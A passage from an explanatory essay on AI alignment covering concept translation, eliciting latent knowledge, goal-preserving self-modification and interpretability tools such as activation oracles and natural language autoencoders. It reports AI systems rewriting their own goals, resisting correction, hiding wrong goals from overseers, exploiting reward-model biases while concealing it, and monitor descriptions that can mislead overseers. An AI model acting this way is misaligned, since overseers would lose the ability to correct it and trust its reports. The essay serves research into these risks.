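Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for error. In their example, Carol has a coin that may be biased, and she considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which in effect tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority is almost redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

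The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. With 1,000 flips, the majority is hard to predict only if the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of the coins.

The coin example also shows that the guarantee can hold in only one direction. If Alice thinks in terms of "mostly heads" and Bob thinks in terms of exact probabilities, Bob can understand Alice almost perfectly. But Alice can't recover Bob's concept from hers, because "mostly heads" could mean a 60% or a 90% chance.

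### Where the guarantee stops

Sometimes there is no natural latent. Suppose two film critics agree about nine films in ten, but either may like a film that the other dislikes. One person might explain their agreement by the quality of the film. Another might suppose that the second critic usually copies the first, and use the first critic's verdict as the latent. Both explanations can predict the same verdicts, yet neither latent determines the other. No fact about the film can be inferred with certainty from either verdict alone, so redundancy fails. If we replaced the critics with two panels of 500 people, the panels' majority verdicts would probably match for most films, and that shared verdict would be much closer to a natural latent.

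The assumption of equal predictions is a more serious problem for advanced AI, because a more capable mind should predict better. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for different predictions. The physician who believes in humours and the one who believes in microbes will expect different patients to fall ill, so nothing in the second physician's model has to correspond to an excess of black bile. But physicists can still use the concepts of Newtonian gravity, because its predictions nearly match those of general relativity in everyday conditions.

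Human concepts are therefore most likely to survive where human predictions are already good. The theorem can still apply in these areas even if people and an AI system disagree elsewhere. For example, they might forecast next month's weather differently but agree about how two nearby thermometers will behave.

Even where the guarantee holds, people may be unable to use it. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that it is simple or that anyone can find it. When Bob's latent is just X₁, the temperature can be recovered only by calculating it from the positions and speeds of countless molecules. A natural latent in a person's mind also guarantees only that the AI system's model contains the human concept. The system's own concepts may still be inaccessible to people, as Bob's exact probabilities were to Alice.

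### Which human concepts qualify?

The best candidates are concepts that leave traces in many places. Almost any patch of a bicycle shows its colour, and almost any part of a dog shows that it's a dog. Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents where something stays the same while everything around it changes. For example, conversations with someone this year and ten years ago will both reveal their native language, even if the conversations have nothing else in common.

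Other concepts depend on human purposes. People group cucumbers with carrots as vegetables because of how they eat them, although a cucumber is botanically a fruit. An AI system that predicts restaurant menus will probably need this concept, while one that predicts how plants grow may not. A mind also has little reason to keep track of who owns a house unless it is trying to predict people, even though the deed, the tax records and the neighbours will usually all identify the same owner.

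The question is harder to answer for values such as fairness. An optimist can point out that people express approval and disapproval throughout their writing, so a system that predicts people well must learn something about what they consider fair. A pessimist can reply that people disagree about fairness, so the same standard can't be inferred from each person's judgements. There might be a natural latent for what most people in a particular town call fair, but not for fairness itself.

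Both could be right about different cases. Nearly everyone condemns stealing from a friend, so a system could learn this from almost any group of people. People disagree much more about inheritance taxes, and have hardly begun to form opinions about what anyone owes a copied digital mind. If advanced AI creates many new situations like this last one, people and AI systems may share the concept of fairness in familiar cases but not in the new ones, which they most need to discuss.

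Sharing a concept of human values is also different from sharing the values. A system could learn exactly what people consider fair and use this knowledge to help or manipulate them.

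## What happens to a mind's words and goals when it rewrites itself?

People usually state their goals in terms of things they believe exist. A physician who stopped believing in humours could still aim to make patients well, but could no longer aim to reduce their black bile. Similarly, when an AI system replaces its model of the world, its goal can refer to things that the new model doesn't include. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

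In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. The agent can't plan until it decides which states of the new model count as having the right temperature.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it. The agent might also find it easier to manipulate the signal than to do the job.

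### Translating a goal

De Blanc tries to translate the goal instead, and tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A program looks for a mapping, φ, that matches each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities, and for a second mapping in the other direction. To test them, the program converts a state from one model to the other, predicts the result of an action there and converts the result back. The mappings are good if this comes close to a direct prediction, and if both models also agree about what the agent will see. The program starts with random mappings and adjusts them little by little to reduce the mismatch.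 The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states o that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

The table shows the best mapping from ten attempts, with rounded probabilities. The last column shows the same mapping applied to a second goal, which is to stand in the third cell from the left.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third cell |
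|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The mapping preserves the original goal well, because the agent still heads for the right-hand end. It may not preserve the second goal. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right, and the mapping keeps only the position from the right. If the programmer chose that cell because it has a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent will now wait in the wrong place. The agent could not have learned from the old model which description mattered.

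De Blanc's method can also fail more seriously, because it compares only what the models predict about actions and sensors. An agent guarding a diamond might start with a model that has only two states: the diamond is there and the camera shows it, or the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand. The agent later learns about glass copies that look identical on camera, so its new model has a third state, in which a copy is on the stand. The method will match this state to the old one in which the camera shows a diamond. The agent will then value the copy as much as the diamond and have no reason to stop a thief who leaves a copy in its place.

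De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and acknowledges that it is ad hoc and too slow for large models. The program also produced different mappings from different starting points, so an agent's goal after the crisis could depend partly on luck.

### Asking a system what it knows

People face a similar translation problem when they ask an AI system about things they care about. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, made this problem well known with another story about a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect the diamond from thieves. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

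Some of these plans will be too complicated for people to follow, and a few may look good only because someone has swapped the diamond or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an additional part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

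At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label 10,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters get all 10,000 right. But if a thief puts a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, the simulator scores better than the translator because it copies their mistakes.

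Christiano and colleagues call one central part of the problem ontology identification, which means finding how the variables in the predictor's model of the world correspond to the ones people use. Sometimes this is easy. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter can search for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. It is harder if the predictor instead forecasts events from principles about society that never refer to any individual's beliefs, as it might. Even if "diamond" is a natural latent, so that a translation must exist, training could still produce the simulator because the simulator is easier to find.

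The report is structured as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would fail. For example, the builder suggests penalising complicated reporters, because a simulator must contain a whole model of human thinking. The breaker replies that a translator must become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

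The builder also suggests penalising reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed whether the thief takes the diamond, whereas a simulator seems to need the finished video. The breaker then imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, the predictor has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be, so a reporter that answers as early as possible would say it is safe.

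### Proposals since 2021

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 and offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal in *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake but a simulator does not. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version of the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model. If the people or software checking the answers make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective will be a simulator. If the checkers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, and no method that uses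 only the agent's behaviour can rule this out.

The theorem doesn't show that a simulator is likely, and it applies only to training methods that don't favour one equally capable agent over another. A method that favours certain internal calculations could avoid this result. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent use the same variables, which leaves out ontology identification. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

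In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to get around imperfect feedback by telling the model how good the feedback is. They trained a small language model on politically slanted writing and labelled each example with the slant of an imaginary editor. They then asked the model to write for an unbiased editor, a label that had never appeared in training. Its responses were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82%, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted training.

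In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with users about sums, even when the users were wrong. Asking the model to answer for a strict evaluator cut its agreement with wrong answers from 48% to 22% on average, but the method failed in three of nine runs. These results are encouraging, but people can already recognize balanced writing and correct sums. For a vault, the label would have to be something like "an evaluator who can see everything", and people couldn't easily check whether the model had understood it.

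There is also evidence that better models report their beliefs more accurately. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then uses that belief to predict its other responses. For the best models, asking once for a probability gives more than 90% of the predictive power of this method. Weaker models summarise their beliefs less well. This suggests that asking a model what it believes is often worthwhile, but a simulator that always answered as a well-informed person would could also score highly.

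Other researchers look inside the model or alter it so that its output reveals more. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model to reveal information held in the model, and describes earlier work in which simple tools recovered correct answers from activations even when the model's output was wrong. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these methods because they don't depend on behaviour alone.

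Some people suspect that no automatic method can solve ontology identification. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argues that if a method could extend a reporter from easy questions to a few hard ones, it could seemingly be repeated until the reporter answered every question from a small set of easy examples, which looks too good to be true. This is a reason for caution, though the participant acknowledges that it isn't a proof.

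### Would an agent keep its goals?

In the cases so far, the goal changed by accident, but an agent that can rewrite itself might also change its goal on purpose. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future. They represent a goal as a utility function, which scores each possible course of events.

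Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. To put numbers on this, say the agent expects an average score of 0.6 per step if it keeps its goal. If it rewrites the goal, it will stop trying and earn only 0.1 per step by the original measure. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a constant score of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would then compare these totals:

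| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present goal, allowing for how the rewrite will change its actions | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's changes to itself are essentially harmless, judged by its original goal, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

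This is good news only if the original goal was right, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it. If designers expect the goal to improve as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It avoids ontological crises by defining goals over the agent's actions and inputs, an approach de Blanc found unsatisfactory. A realistic agent that cares about diamonds would want to keep protecting them, but the theorem doesn't help it decide whether a copy is a diamond.

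### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent can't predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor it builds. A spectator who can't follow a chess program's moves may similarly still expect it to win. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of self-improving agents, introduces a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

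The simplest case is an agent that takes an action only after proving, within some mathematical theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to show that whatever T proves safe really is safe. In symbols, with □P meaning "T proves P", it needs

□P → P

for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". But Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The agent can therefore establish the general claim only if it can prove every action safe in advance. This would include the dangerous ones, in which case its proofs are worthless.

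Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 work on tiling agents, which approve successors built to the same pattern. An agent that requires proof that its successor's theory is reliable cannot approve a successor that uses the agent's own theory, because a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove itself reliable. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one reliable, but that successor can then only approve one with a still weaker theory. An agent that could weaken its theory 100 times, and rewrote itself once a day, would run out of weaker theories in just over three months.

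Some designs avoid the loss of strength but create another problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that a successor will press it. If every version trusts the next to do so, each can wait, and none ever presses the button. Later MIRI work replaced proofs with probabilities. In a 2016 design called logical induction, a reasoner can learn to trust its own future beliefs without proving them correct.

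Current systems mostly test their successors, which avoids the obstacle. But a test gives weaker assurance than a proof and covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Even a proof that a successor is "safe" is useful to people only if the formula for safety means what they think it means.

### A stable goal that nobody can read

A mind can preserve its goal perfectly and still make it impossible for people to read. Say a greenhouse controller starts with a one-line rule to keep the temperature between 18 and 24 degrees. After many rewrites, it has replaced the rule with millions of weights that open and close the vents at exactly the same moments. If u is the old utility function and v is the new one, then

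v(h) = u(h)

for every possible history h of actions and inputs. A realistic agent has no reason to object to this change, and will prefer it if the new version runs faster. Everitt and colleagues point out that some self-modifications are useful precisely because they save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. But a gardener who wants to raise the upper limit to 26 degrees could have edited the old rule in seconds, and will probably have to retrain the new controller.

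The wording of a goal can also stay the same while its meaning changes. The agent that guards the diamond could keep the sentence "Protect the diamond" in its files through every rewrite, while the word "diamond" comes to include glass copies. Someone checking the files would miss this change unless they also tested what the agent does with a glass copy.

### What must stay fixed?

Koch argues that a system can change even the criterion it uses to judge its own changes, but that it must rely on some standard while doing so. If the old criterion approves the new one, the old one still governs the change. If something else approves it, that becomes the standard to examine. Similarly, a country can amend its constitution's amendment procedure, but only by using the existing procedure. People could therefore ask what approved the change at each step, rather than rely on the criterion staying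 the same. Many individually approved steps could still lead to a criterion that the first version of the system would have rejected.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, makes a related point about a system's description of itself. In Perrier's mathematics, an operation U changes the system and an operation R produces its self-description. The trouble starts when the order of the two matters:

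R(U(s)) ≠ U(R(s)).

A system might label every message in its first folder "urgent" and every message in its second "routine". A rewrite then swaps the folders' contents. A message that started in the first folder is marked "urgent" if the system labels it before the swap, but "routine" if the system labels it afterward. The old labeling rule has not carried over, even though the labeling and the swap each worked as intended.

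Perrier calls self-modification weak if it leaves unchanged whatever identifies the system as the same system, and strong if it can change that too. Superintelligence, as usually defined, would be capable of strong self-modification, and Perrier argues that its identity would then depend on what an observer chooses to treat as fixed. In Perrier's view, current systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are not capable of strong self-modification.

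The argument is less worrying than it may sound. Someone who knows that the folders have changed places can correct the labels. A system that can change every part of itself also doesn't have to change them all at once, and can replace one part while the rest keep working. The practical danger is a rewrite that changes the labels and destroys the record of how they changed.

In a 2012 article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?*, Ben Goertzel suggested another way to judge continuity. Roughly, two minds count as versions of each other if one could grow into the other through changes it could at least partly understand as they happened. This allows very large changes overall. A child can understand something of each stage of growing up as it arrives, even though it can't understand the adult it will become.

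"Partly" still allows large changes to accumulate. If each rewrite replaces a random 5% of a mind's concepts, each version shares 95% of its concepts with the next, but only about half of the original concepts remain after 14 rewrites (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49) and about 8% after 50. A person could keep up by learning the new concepts after each rewrite, but someone who returned after 50 rewrites would find the mind mostly unfamiliar. Goertzel's condition also concerns the growing mind's own understanding, and that mind may follow a step that is too difficult or too quick for anyone else.

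Current AI systems may not meet the condition even for themselves, since a system can change blindly. People do somewhat better. Koch suggests they can describe their goals and strategies fairly well, if not always accurately, although they have little access to how their brains work.

### Reasons to stay intelligible

A realistic agent would stay intelligible to people if this served its goals, and for a while it probably would serve them. People give more access and more important work to systems they can check. They can also cooperate more easily with a system they understand, for example by catching a misread instruction before the system acts on it. An agent that has to approve its own successors may also prefer designs that are easy to analyse, although a design that the agent can analyse easily could still baffle people.

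An agent that shares its overseers' goals benefits from making its own goals clear, because a misunderstanding could lead people to shut it down or retrain it. An agent with the wrong goals benefits from hiding them, since a realistic agent resists correction. Both benefit from seeming easy to understand, so a clear and reassuring explanation is weak evidence of which kind of agent wrote it. The human simulator would also produce such explanations, without intending to deceive.

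The main reason to let an AI system stop being understandable to people is efficiency. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost much more to train. In general, training may find useful knowledge with fewer resources than any process that also has to make sense to people.

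A simple calculation shows how trust and efficiency trade off. Suppose an unreadable design does e times as much work as a readable one for the same cost, but people trust it with only a fraction a of the work. The readable design comes out ahead if

e × a < 1.

If the unreadable design is 1.6 times as efficient, people would have to withhold more than 37.5% of the work from it to make the readable design more advantageous. If it is 3.1 times as efficient, they would have to withhold more than 68%. These efficiency figures are Vegesna and Dahal's estimates for deeper networks, used here only as an illustration. Developers currently make this choice, and any one of them that withheld that much work would be at a competitive disadvantage.

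Trust also matters to an agent only while people control something it needs. An agent with its own money and computers would lose little if people stopped giving it work. It might still be intelligible if its designers had made being understood one of its goals, and Everitt and colleagues' result suggests that a realistic agent would keep that goal through its rewrites. But the designers would have to define being understood precisely enough that the agent couldn't meet the goal just by telling people what they already believe.

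## Can a machine's internal states be translated into words?

An overseer who could read a system's activations would depend less on the system's own reports. Early attempts at this used small networks that sent each other lists of numbers. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) named this kind of language "neuralese" and tried to translate it into English.

In one game, two cars have to cross a junction without colliding, and neither driver can see the other car. At each step, the networks driving the cars send each other 64 numbers. They learn to cross fairly reliably, but a person can't tell how by reading the numbers. The networks could be sending the cars' exact positions, or only signaling when the cars enter and leave the junction.

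Translators usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, and neuralese has none. Andreas and colleagues instead recorded nearly 400 games between people who sent each other messages in English. They then treated two messages as equivalent if both would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. If p(z | x) is how often a speaker in situation x sends message z, a listener who receives z should believe

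p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′).

A program works out these beliefs for a neuralese message and for each English phrase, and picks the phrase that gives the closest match. (The full version also allows for what the listener can see.)

Suppose a car is equally likely to be waiting or crossing, and a network sends a certain message only when the car is crossing. People say "ok" 70% of the time in both situations, and otherwise say "waiting" or "crossing", whichever is true. A translator that picks what people most often say in the same situation will choose "ok". But a listener who hears "ok" learns nothing about which situation it is, whereas the network's message and the word "crossing" both make the listener certain that the car is crossing. A translator that picks the word producing the same belief as the message will therefore choose "crossing", even though people say it less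 often.

An accurate translation doesn't always lead to the right action. Andreas and colleagues give the example of a listener who must say whether a shape is large or small, but whose language only has words for "few sides" and "many sides". The possible shapes are a large square, a large hexagon and a small octagon. The accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but it leaves the listener guessing the size. Translating it as "few" would make the listener think of the square and correctly answer "large". Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the networks, not just cooperate with them. They also proved that the listener loses little reward if the translation produces nearly the same beliefs as the original message. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two sets of beliefs differ by at most D (a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence),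 a listener who acts sensibly loses at most √(2D) on average. For a divergence of 0.005, the average loss is at most 0.1.

Messages from the driving game were hard to translate. A simulated human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the network was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 45% for translations based on what people most often say and 77% for messages between people. Messages about colours were easier to translate. The listener did slightly better with these translations than with people's own colour descriptions, which suggests that the networks had found a more effective way to describe colours.

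The method doesn't remove Quine's indeterminacy, because phrases that fit the same situations equally well get the same score. The method also needs a set of possible situations to compare. A game provides one, but nobody can list every situation a language model might represent, so researchers have had to find other methods for these models.

### Dictionaries and oracles

One method breaks each activation into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation h from just a few of them:

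h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where nearly all the a's are zero. The directions d often correspond to recognisable concepts, but they come without names. A person or another model has to look at the passages where a direction is most active and guess what they have in common. A direction labelled "apologies" might really respond to formal letters. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a newer method, acknowledges that tools like this "don't speak for themselves".

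Activation readers produce sentences instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. To use such an oracle, they first run the original model on some text and record its activations. They then write a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with one placeholder for each activation. While the oracle processes the question, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same size:

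h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in ordinary words. It learns to do this from about a million example questions whose answers the researchers already know. These include questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. The researchers also taught models facts about 100 fictional people and then showed them only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35%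 for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the facts weren't in the text, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations.

The oracles are also often wrong, and they rarely express uncertainty because they weren't trained to. Training an oracle on a model can even make it worse at reading that model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied models that hid words such as "leaf" and "moon". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same hidden word. All the oracles were less accurate on models that refused to discuss their hidden word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

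The word was still detectable in the activations of oracles that failed to output it. Perhaps they had learned to ignore it, since it was present throughout their training but seldom the answer to a question. If so, retraining an oracle on a changed model could teach it to ignore the change.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no questions. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If V is the verbaliser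 and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

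This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial style.

The descriptions have led to some useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language well before the model used it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. It's hard to see what question to an oracle would have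 led them to these examples. And if they had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the question itself could have prompted it to guess yes.

The method also did well in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in how its answers were scored, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI agents with the descriptions could work out the underlying cause without seeing the training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. However, agents that could search the documents from which the model had first learned about the biases did well without the descriptions.

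The descriptions also contain many false claims, which researchers call confabulation. A verbaliser given a text about Korean historical records might name a famous chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme are right more often than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and check important ones by other means. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

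### The same score for a false description

A verbaliser and a reconstructor can achieve a good reconstruction score even if the descriptions are consistently false. This follows from Denamganaï's relabelling proof, which applies directly because the two are the partners in Lewis's signalling game and the person reading the description is the outsider.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) when the model suspects a test and (0, 1) when it believes the situation is real. The first pair of networks describes them correctly. In the second pair, the verbaliser swaps the two descriptions and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back.

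| Activation | First pair's description | Second pair's description | Rebuilt by both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The model suspects a test | The model believes this is real | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1) | The model believes this is real | The model suspects a test | (0.2, 0.8) |

The squared errors are 0.02 and 0.08, which average 0.05. Always guessing the average activation, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.5. Both pairs therefore explain 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 90% of the variance, even though an overseer who reads the second pair's descriptions is wrong every time.

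Starting from English summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did almost as well as before. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but weaker evidence against a swap of meanings, because a false sentence stays false when translated, and a reconstructor that had learned the swap could still undo it.

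A less extreme failure has already occurred in an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites. They trained one pair of networks normally and another pair that started from implausible descriptions. The two pairs explained almost the same share of the variance (0.70 and 0.68), but a language-model judge found 7.6% of the first pair's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The second pair was not a relabelled copy of the first, but the result shows that training for reconstruction does little to correct implausible descriptions.

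### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï therefore tested whether the descriptions help a reader distinguish true accounts from false ones. The test used real conversations with two open models, 96 with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, and the natural language autoencoder available for each. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. For example, "trademark" might become "copyright". Denamganaï then tested how well various monitors could pick out the true account using either the description, the activation or the transcript.

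A monitor's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Some rivals look suspicious even without evidence, so each monitor also gets a floor, which is its score when it receives the evidence from a different conversation. The result is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

For example, a language-model judge that read the Qwen descriptions scored 0.615. The floor was 0.563, so it gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. With Gemma's descriptions it gained about 25%. When it read the transcript instead, it gained almost 100% on the original accounts and 92% when the true account was reworded. The high scores for the transcript were partly guaranteed, because Denamganaï had used a judge that could read the transcript to filter the rivals. Even so, the details that separated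 true accounts from false ones were in the text the model had read, and most of them were missing from the descriptions or hard to recover.

The monitors did much better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. For Qwen, nearly all the monitors that worked from a description or an activation then gained between 58% and 74%. A description can show that a conversation is about protecting a brand name without showing whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. Denamganaï expected this gap because training compares each reconstruction only with its own target, so the verbaliser gets no reward for ruling out a similar but false account.

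Private conventions could also have caused the gap, so Denamganaï swapped the two reconstructors. Gemma's reconstructor found the true account from Qwen's descriptions at least as well as Qwen's own did. Gemma's descriptions did contain some private conventions, since Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more from them than Qwen's did, at least before the true account was reworded. But the monitors struggled to tell true accounts from false ones with both models, so private conventions can't be the main reason for the gap.

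Other activation readers did no better. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle and at most 7% from the logit lens, a simple method that lists the words an activation would produce if it came from the network's last layer. The oracle's result may understate its ability, because Denamganaï gave it only a general request to describe the text and used a layer it had not been trained on.

An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need a description of it, so a second experiment tested something the transcript doesn't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two cases look alike in the transcript, but Denamganaï could tell them apart by asking each question again without the hint.

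A simple classifier could often tell the two cases apart from the activations. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%. However, Denamganaï looked at only one position in each prompt, and larger models with better verbalisers may give different results.

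### Finding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) give a philosophical account of the problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps to identify the activation. The second part makes a claim about what the activation does, and may not be needed to reconstruct it. If the second part were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

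Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support this. Deleting a true claim about the text from the descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewarded closeness to the subject would produce this pattern, because true claims are usually the closest. Such a score would also explain why false claims did not become rarer with training.

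Supporters of the method can reply that the descriptions sometimes capture what an activation does. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended its next line with the new rhyme instead of "rabbit".

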